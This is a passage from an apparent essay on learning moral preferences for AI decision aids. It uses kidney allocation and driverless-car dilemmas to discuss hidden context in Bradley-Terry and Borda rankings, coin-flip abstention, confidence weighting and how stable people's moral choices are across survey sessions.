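A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, but B has the highest Borda count because everyone prefers B to C. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of answers about each pair therefore ranks B first. It predicts that only 42 per cent of people would choose A over B, although 60 per cent did. The model predicted 60 per cent before C was added to the survey, so its prediction changed even though nobody changed their mind about A or B.

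The linear utility model, whose two features are life-years and dependents, makes the same predictions here. Its weights imply that one dependent is worth about 3.6 years of life, a rate that no judge would accept in any real case. Judges who picture a small child prefer A to B, so they must value the dependent at more than four years. Those who picture an adult prefer C to A, so they must value the dependent at less than two. If the dependent is really a small child, everyone would choose A over B, but the model ranks B higher. If the dependent is really an adult, everyone would choose C over A, but the model ranks A higher.

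Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof of the result in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* and trace its central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. At the best fit, the model's average predicted chance that an option wins must equal the average share of comparisons it won. The predicted average rises with the option's score, so an option that won a larger share must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited answers and a separate score for every option. A linear model with few features cannot always give every option the score this equation requires, so its ranking may differ from the Borda order, though it doesn't in this example.

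Hidden context is not always harmful. If one option beats another under every assumption that people make, it also has the higher Borda count, as B does against C. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) builds on this property, treating a single score as reliable only for pairs on which all hidden contexts agree. *AllotNet* (2026), which models moral judgments about humanitarian aid, cites the Borda result as a reason for its design and warns that the Borda rule can favour an option that harms a minority. It adds that the rule can rank a "dominated" option highest, but this can't happen if "dominated" means worse under every assumption.

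Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if the hidden context affects every option independently and to the same degree, the model will rank the options by their average utility across all the hidden cases. The kidney example does not meet this condition, because people have to guess the age of A's dependent, whereas B and C have no dependents.

### Can more data or a different formula help?

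Average utility matters because people's choices don't show how much is at stake for them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Reading about it would take them a moment, but poorer students may need the information to see how they could afford college. A model trained on everyone's choices learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited answers. They don't claim that average utility is always the better guide, because a system that follows it may let the people with the most extreme preferences determine the outcome.

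Later work examines what extra information would be enough. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), the ranking by average utility can be unlearnable with only two types of people if the data do not show who gave which answer. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) considers how many times researchers would have to question the same person about the same task. One large collection of chatbot comparisons had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Moral surveys can collect more answers per person. The kidney data used to test cognitively faithful models had over 300. But repeated answers help only while the hidden context stays the same, so they would help less with a judge who imagines a different dependent each time.

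Another response is to change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues point out that if developers replace the answers about each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model, it follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. *Differential Voting* (2026) proposes training formulas that approximate this rule and others. In the table, the Copeland rule would put A first, in line with the majority. But if A's dependent were an adult, it would still give the kidney to the wrong patient, because the majority had pictured a child. No voting rule can fix this, because the respondents were answering different questions.

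Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy, distributional preference learning, which aims first to detect the problem. The model gives each option a range of possible scores instead of a single score. The range is wide if people's answers about that option seem to depend on something unrecorded. They tested the method on artificial data in which a hidden variable affected only the options above a certain value. The ordinary model's scores followed the Borda count, while the new model gave wide ranges only to the options that the hidden variable affected.

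In a kidney survey, such a model might give a wide range to every patient with a dependent. That would be a useful warning, but it would not identify the missing fact, and a wide range could equally reflect a disagreement about values. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparisons between options reveal only how wide one range is relative to another, because doubling every average score and every range leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. To set the scale, people would also have to judge single options against two fixed standards.

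### Judgments when the outcome is uncertain

Some information is missing because nobody has it. A survey may state that a patient will live 12 more years, but a doctor can only give probabilities for different survival times. Studies of driverless cars usually leave out this kind of uncertainty too. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* acknowledges that its dilemmas present who will live and who will die as certain, which it never is in a real situation.

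*How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reintroduces uncertainty about who will be hit. In its first experiment, 872 people recruited online read about a car that suddenly finds a pedestrian in its path. The car can brake and stay in its lane, possibly hitting the pedestrian, or brake and swerve, possibly hitting a bystander on the pavement. The chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20, 50 or 80 per cent. Some participants read that the chance of hitting the bystander was 50 per cent, and others that the car could not estimate it. All participants said what the car should do and how acceptable each action would be.

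When participants knew both risks, their answers depended heavily on the numbers. *To crash or swerve?* (2018), the Society for Risk Analysis's summary of the study, reports that nobody wanted the car to swerve when the pedestrian's risk was 20 per cent and the bystander's was 50 per cent. When both risks were 50 per cent, people still rated staying in the lane as more acceptable. When the bystander's risk was unknown, the numbers had less influence and about 70 per cent preferred the car to stay in its lane. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (Kahl, 2021) reports that, with the bystander's risk unknown, participants wanted a driverless car to stay in its lane even when it had an 80 per cent chance of hitting the pedestrian, but did not want the same of a human driver.

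If people had simply assumed that the unknown risk was 50 per cent, the two groups would have given the same answers. They may have imagined a higher risk on the pavement, or stopped comparing risks and fallen back on a rule. Meder and colleagues favour the second explanation and describe staying in the lane as a default that people find reasonable even when it does not minimise expected harm. The sample calls for some caution, since Kahl reports that 776 of the 1,648 participants dropped out or were excluded.

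The second experiment, with 766 people, tested whether knowing the outcome changed the judgment. About 40 per cent said swerving was the better choice if the car had swerved and hit nobody, but fewer than 20 per cent did if it had swerved and hit someone. If the car had stayed in its lane, the outcome did not affect what people thought it should have done.

Two other studies also found that risk matters. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) asked people to program a car to save either five pedestrians or its own driver. Across four experiments, most chose the pedestrians, but their choice depended partly on the perceived risk of injury. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, participants positioned a car between two others instead of choosing who would die. This let them trade one person's risk against another's in small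 steps. As passengers, they accepted small risks to themselves for the benefit of others. This surprised the researchers, because people in earlier surveys had approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers but wanted their own car to protect them. To check that participants had understood the task, the researchers asked 51 of them where their own risk was lowest, and they correctly placed the car in the middle.

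A stand-in trained on dilemmas whose outcomes are certain would have no data on these effects. It is hard to say how large they would be in kidney allocation. Drivers have an obvious default, which is to brake and stay in the lane, but a person choosing between two patients has none, except perhaps to favour whoever has waited longer. That person may rely on waiting time more when a survey gives the outcome as "probably 12 years, possibly 2" than when it gives it as "12 years".

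### Predicting what people would judge if they knew more

The main reply to these difficulties is Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's plan to predict what informed, rational and impartial people would judge. The plan draws on the "ideal observer" tradition in moral philosophy, on which, roughly, an act is wrong if and only if such observers would disapprove of it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg make the weaker claim that these observers' judgments would be evidence of what is right. Their best argument is that correcting people's judgments for ignorance and bias applies a standard those people already accept. When people criticise an opponent's moral view as ignorant or biased, they imply that moral views should not rest on ignorance or bias.

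Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite as precedent a claim by US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall. In *Furman v. Georgia*, a 1972 death penalty case, Marshall argued that most Americans did not know the facts they would need to judge capital punishment. In 1976 he repeated his conclusion that they would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable" if they were better informed. This prediction became known as the Marshall hypothesis. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg state that Sarat and Vidmar confirmed it in 1976, and conclude that statistical methods can reveal what the public would believe in better circumstances. However, that is one study of one issue, and evidence of a general shift in opinion is not enough for a stand-in, which has to predict how particular people would judge particular cases after learning facts that nobody has told them.

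For kidneys, they would correct for ignorance by varying how much respondents are told, and for confusion by describing patients with three, six or nine features to see whether a feature's influence changes. A correction for ignorance can work well, as in the case of the hundred judges. If a researcher tells a second group that A's dependent is an adult, all of them choose B. The researcher can then correct the model, and the original hundred would agree with the correction.

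But the researcher must first suspect that the dependent's age matters, and someone has to choose and word the information. An accurate briefing on what years of dialysis do to a patient might move people in the opposite direction from an accurate briefing on what a parent's death does to a child. Even a passing remark can have an effect, as the interviewer's figures on dialysis seem to have had on some interviewees' cut-offs for waiting time. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg offer a partial safeguard by proposing that new information should count if the respondents themselves see it as relevant. This lets respondents reject irrelevant facts, but it can't help with a relevant fact that nobody thought to show them.

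Knowing more does not always improve a judgment. In Meder and colleagues' second experiment, some participants learned that the swerving car had hit someone, while others judged the same choice in advance. The outcome could not have been known when the car had to act, so most people would call the influence of that knowledge hindsight bias. A researcher correcting for ignorance would therefore add some facts and withhold others, but the data alone can't show which to add and which to withhold. Informing people can also confuse them, because nine features leave fewer gaps than three but are harder to keep in mind. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that it may be hard to tell whether a respondent who judges differently with nine features is confused or has a good reason.

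Corrected judgments are also difficult to check. Researchers can check an ordinary prediction against people's answers. They can test a corrected one by briefing a new group and seeing whether it judges as the model predicted. This test is fair, but it covers only the facts in the briefing. Nobody is fully informed and free of bias, so no group's answers could confirm the full correction. If the corrected model contradicts what most people say, it may have removed their errors or introduced new ones.

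Predictions for one person are harder still. If a briefing lowers the share of people who choose A from 60 to 50 per cent, ten people in a hundred may have switched to B, or forty may have switched to B and thirty to A. The difference may not matter to a policymaker who wants a summary of informed opinion, but a model of one surgeon's judgments has to predict how that surgeon would respond. The reliable way to find out is to brief the surgeon and ask, which makes the prediction unnecessary.

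If a prediction settles the case and nobody asks the surgeon, a patient could be denied a kidney because of a judgment that no one has made.

### Letting judges ask for facts

A simpler remedy is to let respondents ask for the facts they want. The survey would still show two patients, but a respondent could ask how old the dependent is before choosing. Respondents would then choose much of the information themselves, based on what matters to them. If half of them ask for the dependent's age, the researcher learns that age should be added to the list of features. The answers also become part of the data, so the facts respondents asked about are no longer hidden context.

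Letting respondents ask for missing facts works only for gaps they notice. Someone who pictures a toddler without realising that the text doesn't mention one has no reason to ask, so researchers would still need to test how facts that nobody requested affect judgments. Respondents might also ask about a patient's race or religion, which most of them say should not count, and someone would have to decide whether to answer. Researchers would need to prepare far more detail for each invented patient. Some disagreement would remain even if all respondents had all the facts.

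Asking also takes time, which the surgeon woken at 3 a.m. did not have, but the respondents could have asked most of their questions in advance. If those questions show that people want to know a dependent's age, the hospital can record it for every patient on its list. The hundred judges would all choose A or all choose B depending on that age, so a system could decline to make a prediction for any patient whose record lacks it and prompt the staff to fill it in.

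## Low confidence and the refusal to choose

People can have all the facts about two patients and still be unsure who should get the kidney. A forced choice hides that doubt.

Suppose a hundred people in each of two towns are asked whether patient A or patient B should get a kidney. In the undecided town everyone is torn, and each person has a 55 per cent chance of choosing A if forced to choose. In the divided town, 55 people are sure that A should get the kidney and 45 are sure that B should. A gets exactly 55 votes in the divided town and about 55 in the undecided town, usually between 45 and 65. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to each town's pooled answers gives about the same gap between the patients' scores, ln(0.55/0.45) or roughly 0.2. It predicts that a respondent picked at random has a 55 per cent chance of choosing A, which is correct in both towns.

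A hospital still has reason to treat the towns differently. Whichever patient got the kidney, hardly anyone in the undecided town would object, but at least 45 people in the divided town would be sure that the hospital had made the wrong choice. The hospital could detect this difference by asking everyone a second time.

A forced choice can also make people look more certain than they are. If everyone in the undecided town thinks A has a very slightly better claim, and always votes that way, A gets all one hundred votes. The model is then trained on a unanimous preference, even though the voters would barely mind if B got the kidney.

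### Reasons for being unsure

The simplest reason for low confidence is that the patients are nearly equal, as when one would gain a few weeks more than the other. Little depends on the choice, so the system can apply any fair tie-break without waking the surgeon.

Some people are torn because they can't compare the values at stake, such as ten more years for one patient and a parent at home for another patient's children. Adding a month to the first patient's expected life would settle a near tie, but it would not help someone who has no common scale for the two values. A linear score can't represent this, because any extra month raises the first patient's score and so breaks a tie. Someone has to decide how to trade off the two values, and since that decision will affect later patients too, a committee should make it as policy.

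Other people are unsure of the facts, in which case the system should ask for the missing fact. Still others know the facts but are unsure which principle to apply, such as whether a kidney should go to the patient who would benefit most or to the one who has waited longest. More medical detail won't resolve that, but time and argument might.

Philosophers have proposed a way to act before such doubts are resolved. A person gives each moral theory a credence, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly they believe it, and the credences add up to 1. Each theory scores each action, and the best action has the highest average score, weighted by credence. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) applies this to AI systems. They mostly use a credence to mean the share of a population that favours a theory, but note that it can also mean one individual's confidence. A credence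 of 0.55 could therefore describe either of the two towns.

Szabo and Modgil argue that credences in moral theories should change with the circumstances. Their example is a firefighting robot that can save either an unconscious patient or a store of scarce insulin. If the robot has no time to work out how many lives the insulin would save, it should give less credence to the theory that judges actions by their consequences, but only when scoring the insulin option. They prove that this can break the seemingly obvious rule that the system should prefer an action if every theory does.

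An invented kidney case shows how an option that every principle favours can still lose. Benefit and fairness each start with a credence of 0.5. Patient X scores 10 on benefit and 2 on fairness, and patient Y scores 9 and 1, so both principles favour X. But X's prognosis is a guess, so for X alone the credence drops to 0.1 in benefit and rises to 0.9 in fairness. X's total is now 1.0 + 1.8 = 2.8, while Y's is 4.5 + 0.5 = 5, so Y gets the kidney. Szabo and Modgil see this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and they don't necessarily consider it a fault. Lowering X's expected benefit directly would be simpler and would keep doubt about a prognosis separate from doubt about a principle.

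The last reason is reluctance to take responsibility. One participant in Keswani and colleagues' interviews chose a patient because ten more years of life could be enough for that patient's child to grow up, then added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Someone like this may have a clear view but not want to be the one who acts on it. A system that records the reluctance as a tie discards that view. It would be better to keep the view and share the responsibility, for instance among a committee.

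### What happens when people can flip a coin

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) showed participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk fifteen pairs of patients, described by age, drinking before diagnosis and number of child dependents. One group of 62 could choose either patient or decline by choosing to "flip a coin", while another group of 60 had to choose a patient. The first group chose the coin in 275 of its 930 answers, or 30 per cent.

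Many people who would flip a coin between two patients do lean towards one of them, although researchers commonly assume that people decline to choose only when the options are about equal. If that assumption were right, ignoring the coin flips, or counting each one as half a vote for each patient, would give the same split as in the group that had to choose. In that group, the more popular patient in each pair received 83 per cent of the votes overall. In the group with the coin, the figure was 89 per cent ignoring the flips and 77 per cent splitting them. Both differences were statistically significant, though the test treated one person's fifteen answers as if they came from fifteen people, which overstates the certainty. If the groups were otherwise alike, about 70 per cent of the answers that would have been coin flips went to the more popular patient when there was no coin.

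Two of the questions show how misleading forced answers can be:

| | Had to choose | Could flip a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Question 10 | 54 to 6 | 22 to 5, and 35 coin flips |
| Question 11 | 43 to 17 | 41 to 12, and 9 coin flips |

A Bradley-Terry model fitted only to the forced answers would infer a score gap of about 2.2 on question 10 and 0.9 on question 11. The preference on question 10 would look much stronger, yet more than half of the people allowed to flip a coin on that question did so, compared with 15 per cent on question 11. McElfresh and colleagues describe the same pattern for two patients who differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Nearly everyone who has to choose picks the lighter drinker, because that is the only difference between the patients, but most would rather flip a coin. If a model learned a large weight for drinking from such pairs, drinking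 could outweigh things people care about more.

However, the same patient came out ahead in both groups on all fifteen questions. The forced answers were good enough for a system that only needs to know which of these patients most people prefer.

### Five rules for declining

To find out why people decline to choose, the team gave a larger sample forty random pairs each. After attention checks, 132 people remained in each of two groups, one with the coin and one without. The team set aside the 26 people who had the coin but never used it, then tested five possible rules on each of the other 106. Every rule uses a linear utility score U for each patient and a threshold λ, both estimated from the person's answers. The "gap" is the absolute difference between the two patients' scores.

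| Rule | The person declines when | People for whom it predicted best |
|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | the patients are close: gap < λ | 29 |
| Max-δ | the patients are far apart: gap > λ | 11 |
| Min-U | both score low: U(A) < λ and U(B) < λ | 8 |
| Max-U | both score high: U(A) > λ and U(B) > λ | 22 |
| Dom | neither patient leads by at least λ on every feature | 0 |

A small neural network predicted best for another 30 people, a standard model without any such rule for five, and random guessing for one.

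People don't follow rules exactly, so each fitted model gives a score S to each of the three responses and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(response) = exp(S of that response) / [exp(S_A) + exp(S_B) + exp(S_coin)]

For Min-δ, S_A is U(A) − U(B), S_B is U(B) − U(A), and S_coin is λ. If B leads by 0.3 and λ is 0.5, the person flips a coin 44 per cent of the time, chooses B 36 per cent and chooses A 20 per cent. As B's lead grows, the coin becomes less likely.

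Min-δ, the rule closest to the common assumption, was the most successful of the five, but it came first for only about a quarter of these people. Max-U did nearly as well, which suggests that some people decline to choose because both patients seem to deserve the kidney. The evidence for any one rule is modest, because each model was fitted to only twenty answers per person and tested on another twenty. For the median person, Max-U and Min-δ gave the actual answers a typical probability of 43 or 44 per cent, compared with 41 for the standard model and 33 for guessing. The neural network almost perfectly reproduced the answers it was trained on, but for the median person it predicted new answers slightly worse than guessing.

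McElfresh and colleagues also fitted the rules to the group that had no coin. They assumed that a person who wanted to decline would either reconsider the pair until one patient won or choose at random. Min-δ, which has people declining when patients are close, and Max-δ, which has them declining when patients are far apart, fitted these answers equally well, so forced answers could not settle which rule people follow. Max-U fitted best for only one of the 132 people. The team suggests that people may use Max-U only when they can decline, or that the team's assumptions about forced choices are wrong.

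The team was also surprised that Max-δ fitted anyone, since under this model people flip a coin when one patient seems much better than the other. Someone who thinks age should not count might behave like this, because the further apart two patients are in age, the more a choice between them would look like discrimination.

### Equal treatment as an answer

Declining to choose can express a firm moral view. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argue that the Moral Machine experiment missed such a view. The Moral Machine team concluded from participants' choices that people want driverless cars to favour some people over others, for instance the young over the old. But participants had to pick who would die and could not say that a car should ignore age or sex.

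Bigman and Gray surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Half the questionnaires forced a choice, such as killing men to save women or the reverse, and the others added the option to treat both groups' lives equally. In the forced choice, 87.7 per cent saved women, but 97.9 per cent chose equal treatment when it was available. In a further study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road, and about 90 per cent preferred one that considered only factors such as the number of deaths over one that also considered age, sex and status.

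In a reply printed with Bigman and Gray's comment, the Moral Machine team objected that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. One could also describe the third option as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this objection and run another study, in which the third option was to decide who to save and who to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it for sex, fitness and status. But the team pointed out that on half the questions the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points. On the question about obeying the law, 53 per cent now wanted to spare the law-abiding.

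The team also had unpublished data from sliders that users could set for each factor after their thirteen dilemmas, with equal treatment in the middle. Among 585,531 users, the most common setting was equality for sex and fitness, which had also had weak effects in the dilemmas. For age, users still favoured the young. Social status was the only factor with a clear conflict, since users had favoured high-status people in the dilemmas but most often set the slider to equality.

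The two sides therefore agree about sex, fitness and status, and disagree mainly about age, for which about 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's respondents had chosen equality. The sliders don't settle that question. Each one started at an estimate based on the user's dilemma answers, which may have influenced where people left it, and these users had just decided who should die in thirteen dilemmas. The reply allows that people may not have settled preferences on such matters, in which case each method would elicit a different part of what they think. It also concedes that users of the original dilemmas had no way to state a preference for equality, which is the most important point for stand-ins. A car trained on those choices would act on a status bias that the people who made them reject.

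### Giving confident answers more weight

If forced choices hide how confident people are, researchers could ask them and give confident answers more weight. Suppose sixty people lean towards A, with a weight of 0.2 each, and forty are sure of B, with a weight of 1 each. B then wins by 40 to 12. Weighting by confidence is an improvement only if confident people are better judges, or if a strong conviction deserves more influence whether or not it is right.

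In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) collected 54,827 verdicts on 135 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where users judge who is at fault, and had a language model classify each comment as certain or uncertain. When the minority was smaller than about 30 per cent, the majority was usually more certain, but near an even split either side could be. This suggests that weighting verdicts by certainty would mostly enlarge majorities that were already clear, and could reverse narrow ones.

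Chen and colleagues then asked 2,159 people to judge two of the disputes each, say how confident they were, and judge again. In a control group that learned nothing about other people's opinions, people changed their verdict or lost confidence in 5.3 per cent of judgments. The figure was 15.9 per cent among those who saw what share of forum users agreed with them. Among judgments that did not start at full confidence, confidence rose in 8.6 per cent of cases in the control group and about 26 per cent after people saw how others had divided. These people were given no arguments, so their confidence partly reflects how many others they think agree with them.

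More than half of the first judgments were at the top of the four-point confidence scale, so weighting votes by confidence could not have distinguished between them. People would also have a reason to exaggerate their confidence if they knew it gave them more votes.

The study did not test whether confident people judge more consistently or know more. They may be more consistent, since people change their answers more often on kidney pairs they find difficult, but a prejudiced person can be consistent too. Researchers could separately test whether confident people are better informed by measuring respondents' knowledge of dialysis and transplants.

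Confidence is safer to use when modelling one person's answers. Researchers could give less weight to the choices a surgeon was unsure of, without having to decide whether his "very sure" means the same as a colleague's. As another method, Keswani and colleagues suggest leaving out one fact about a patient and asking the person for the value that would make the two patients equal. A surgeon might say that B would need to have waited four years longer. That measures the strength of his preference in years of waiting, and if he can give only a range, its width shows how unsure he is.

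### Passing hard cases to a person

A system could decline to decide and call a person whenever its prediction is close to even, say between 40 and 60 per cent. But it would do so in both the undecided town and the divided town, even though a coin toss might satisfy people in the first, while people in the second have a real dispute to settle. To distinguish the two, the system would have to know when people would rather not choose.

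Predicting when people will decline to choose has proved difficult. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) trained language models on 30 answers from each of 132 people who had the coin option, and tested them on each person's other ten. When the trained models chose the coin, the person had chosen a patient more than 60 per cent of the time. The models also missed over three quarters of the cases in which the person had flipped. The best of them predicted 66 per cent of these people's answers correctly, compared with 77 per cent of answers from people who had to choose a patient, and simpler models trained on the same data did about as well. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the models were given information only about the patients, with nothing to indicate whether the person answering flipped coins often or never.

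Even a system that declined in exactly the right cases would still need the surgeon to be available, which is the problem it was supposed to solve. If it declined as often as people chose to flip a coin in McElfresh and colleagues' first study, it would wake him at 3 a.m. for three decisions in ten. Those would be the hardest decisions, and the system would make only the easier ones for him. It would also need a fallback, such as choosing the patient who has waited longest, for nights when he did not answer in time.

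A hospital can avoid some of this by running the model on past or invented patients before any kidney arrives. A committee can then discuss the cases in which the model abstains and write a rule for each recurring kind. This seems the best use of abstention. The surgeon is woken less often because the committee has given its input earlier, so this does not show that a hospital can do without human input.

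### Drawing lots

A lottery gives both patients a chance and doesn't require anyone to be available at 3 a.m. If their claims are equal, a coin flip is arguably fairer than choosing one patient because of a single weekly drink. In the divided town, a hospital could also use a weighted lottery that gives A a 55 per cent chance, so that the smaller camp's preferred patient would be chosen in about 45 cases out of a hundred instead of never.

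For the other kinds of doubt, a lottery is a poor answer. When people are unsure because the record omits a dependent's age, it would be better to call and find out than to flip a coin. When they can't compare two values, a coin flip settles the case but makes the next one no easier. McElfresh and colleagues note that people may flip a coin because they think it fair, or because they want to avoid a difficult decision and perhaps the responsibility for it. Copying flips made to avoid a decision would give patients random outcomes to spare the feelings of survey respondents who will never meet them. A lottery also gives up one of the main attractions of a model, its consistent treatment of identical cases.

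Somebody must also decide which cases are close enough for a lottery, and survey answers don't settle that. On question 10, 35 of 62 people chose to flip a coin. The other 27 chose a patient, and 22 of them chose the same one. A hospital that followed the majority would draw lots, while one that counted only those who chose a patient would give the kidney to the patient favored by 22 people.

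## Opinions that change between one asking and the next

People who are unsure which of two patients to choose, and who can't opt for a coin flip, may choose patient A on Monday and patient B on Thursday. A survey that asks each question once records only Monday's choice, and a model fitted to that survey could keep applying that choice for years.

Researchers measure these changes in two ways. To find a person's response stability, they repeat a question and calculate the share of times the person gives their most frequent answer. Someone who chooses A eight times out of ten has a response stability of 80 per cent, and with two options the figure can't fall below 50 per cent. To find model stability, they fit one model to a person's answers from one day and another to those from a different day, then check how often the two models predict the same choice. Model stability also covers questions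 that the researchers didn't repeat.

### The same patients again

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people about the same sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can sacrifice some people to save others, three times, six to eight days apart. According to *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), 8 to 20 per cent of those participants changed their answer about whether the person should make the sacrifice.

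Boerstler and colleagues tested whether the same happens when people choose between two patients, a task closer to the surveys that AI researchers use. They recruited 30 people for Study One and 82 for Study Two, and invited them to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each session. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once in Study One and twice in Study Two. To make the repeats harder to notice, they varied which patient appeared on the left and the order of the features. They analysed the answers of people who gave at least 300, which left 19 people in Study One and 52 in Study Two.

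Response stability was about 99 per cent on the easy pairs and between 86 and 88 per cent on the three hard pairs in Study Two. In one of these hard pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work. On the hard pairs, some participants never changed their answer, while others chose each patient half the time. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed their answer on any of the six pairs. Stability was higher on the hard pairs in Study One, at 90 to 95 per cent, but two of those pairs had divided participants less than intended.

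Carelessness does not explain much of this. Study Two asked people to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2 per cent of the time, so few of the changes can have been accidental clicks. People also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For the pair just described, they averaged 13.7 seconds on those answers and 9.1 on the usual ones. Having many differences to consider did not by itself make people waver. One of the easy pairs differed on five features, as all the hard ones did, yet answers to it were 99 per cent stable.

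People's answers were less stable when they saw the two patients as nearly equal. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a linear model to each person's answers to score the patients, and on the hard pairs the gap between the two scores had a correlation of 0.43 with stability. The method may have produced part of this correlation, because it also used the unstable answers to estimate the gap. A later study estimated the gap from other questions only and found the same relationship.

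### Comparing one day's model with another's

For model stability, the team fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session, then had the models predict the choice for every possible pair of patients. The table shows how often two random forests agreed on average:

| Models compared | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 81% | 80% |
| Different people | 75% | 73% |
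| Artificial judge who never wavers, different sessions | 88% | 89% |

The first row falls about a fifth short of 100 per cent, but only part of that gap comes from people changing their minds. Each model comes from about 60 answers, which leave many cases undetermined, so two models of the same person can disagree even if the person has not changed at all. The artificial judge in Study Two shows how much disagreement arises this way. It always gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, breaking ties by elderly dependents, life-years, obesity and working hours, in that order. It answered the same questions as the real participants, yet its models agreed only 89 per cent of the time. People therefore fell about 7 to 9 percentage points short of a perfectly consistent judge, less than half the gap that the raw figures suggest.

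Boerstler and colleagues take this shortfall as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions. It could also occur if people keep the same priorities but waver on close cases, since random answers also make the fitted models differ. To separate the two explanations, the team would have needed a second artificial judge, with fixed weights and some randomness in its answers.

The researchers were also surprised that people agreed with themselves only about 6 points more than with each other. This comparison understates how consistent people are, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, at least 300 answers, while the same-person models used one session each and so contained more error.

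### Four hundred people over three to five sessions

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with more people and eight features per patient. After attention checks, 1,227 participants remained, and 404 of them completed at least three of the five sessions. Every session again included the same six pairs, each shown twice. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair, and least often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. People who spread their attention over many features also gave less stable answers.

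This study measures model stability by how far two models of the same person agree beyond chance. If two models agree on 80 per cent of pairs and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, the score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Scores were lower when more time passed between sessions, but the correlation was only −0.12. Over a week or so, the time between sessions explained little of the disagreement between a person's models.

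The team divided participants at the median of each measure, so "unstable" here means less stable than the typical participant.

| Group | People | How their models changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable models | 147 | relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable answers, unstable models | 49 | did the same, but began with more features in play |
| Unstable answers, stable models | 55 | kept using many features, with little change |
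| Unstable answers, unstable models | 153 | kept using many features and shifted the importance of each |

The model-stability total adds up the agreement between consecutive sessions. Unless the team corrected for missing sessions, people who attended only three sessions would tend to count as unstable. The groups are therefore better evidence that people change in different ways than of how many people change in each way.

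Instability made people harder to predict. A neural version of the Bradley-Terry model, fitted to each person separately, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group unstable on both measures than for the group stable on both. The difference was 5 points for GPT-2, an old and small language model trained on everyone's pooled answers. However, GPT-2 made more errors than the individual models in all four groups, including the one unstable on both measures.

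### The ceiling on accuracy

Some of these errors are unavoidable. Suppose a person faced with a certain pair chooses A 86 per cent of the time, and nothing in the data shows which answer they will give today. A model that predicts A with probability q will match them this often:

q × 0.86 + (1 − q) × 0.14 = 0.14 + 0.72q

The result is highest when q is 1, which means the model always predicts A and is right 86 per cent of the time. No fixed prediction can match the person more often than that on this question, whatever formula or amount of data it is based on. A language model that imitates a respondent can fairly be judged against the same limit.

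A model that copied the person's wavering, by predicting A at random 86 per cent of the time, would do worse than one that always predicted A. It would match the person's answer about 76 per cent of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), rather than 86 per cent. Two of the person's own answers also agree about 76 per cent of the time, so a model that always predicts A predicts their next answer better than their last answer does. That adds to the case for giving the tired surgeon an assistant, provided that his judgments vary around a view he usually holds.

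The ceiling over many questions is the average of the ceilings for each question. Across the six repeated pairs in Study Two, response stability averaged 93 per cent. The best models that Cousins and colleagues fitted to choices from the same research predicted about 90 per cent of those choices correctly, so people's inconsistency may account for much of the models' error. Nobody repeated the other pairs, so the exact share is unknown.

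The true ceiling is probably a little lower than the measured one. Someone who answered by tossing a fair coin each time should have a stability of 50 per cent, but whichever answer came up more often would count as their usual one. On average they would score about 59 per cent over twenty askings and 66 per cent over six.

The ceiling also applies only to predictions that stay the same across sessions. One person might choose A in five sessions and then B in the next five, while another alternates between A and B for ten sessions. Both have a response stability of 50 per cent, but a model that repeated the first person's previous answer would be right eight times out of nine, because that person switched only once. Response stability doesn't reflect the order of the answers, which is the best clue to whether someone is wavering or has changed their mind.

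Individual wavering matters less if a hospital only wants to summarise a group's opinion. Suppose 52 people each give their usual answer 86 per cent of the time, independently of one another. On any one day, the group's split would typically be within about five points of its long-run value. A five-point shift is enough to reverse the 53 to 47 split on the pair described above. With 5,200 people, the typical shift would be within about half a point. A larger group does not help if everyone's opinion shifts together, for example after a news story about a patient who died waiting.

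### Close cases are the most informative and the least reliable

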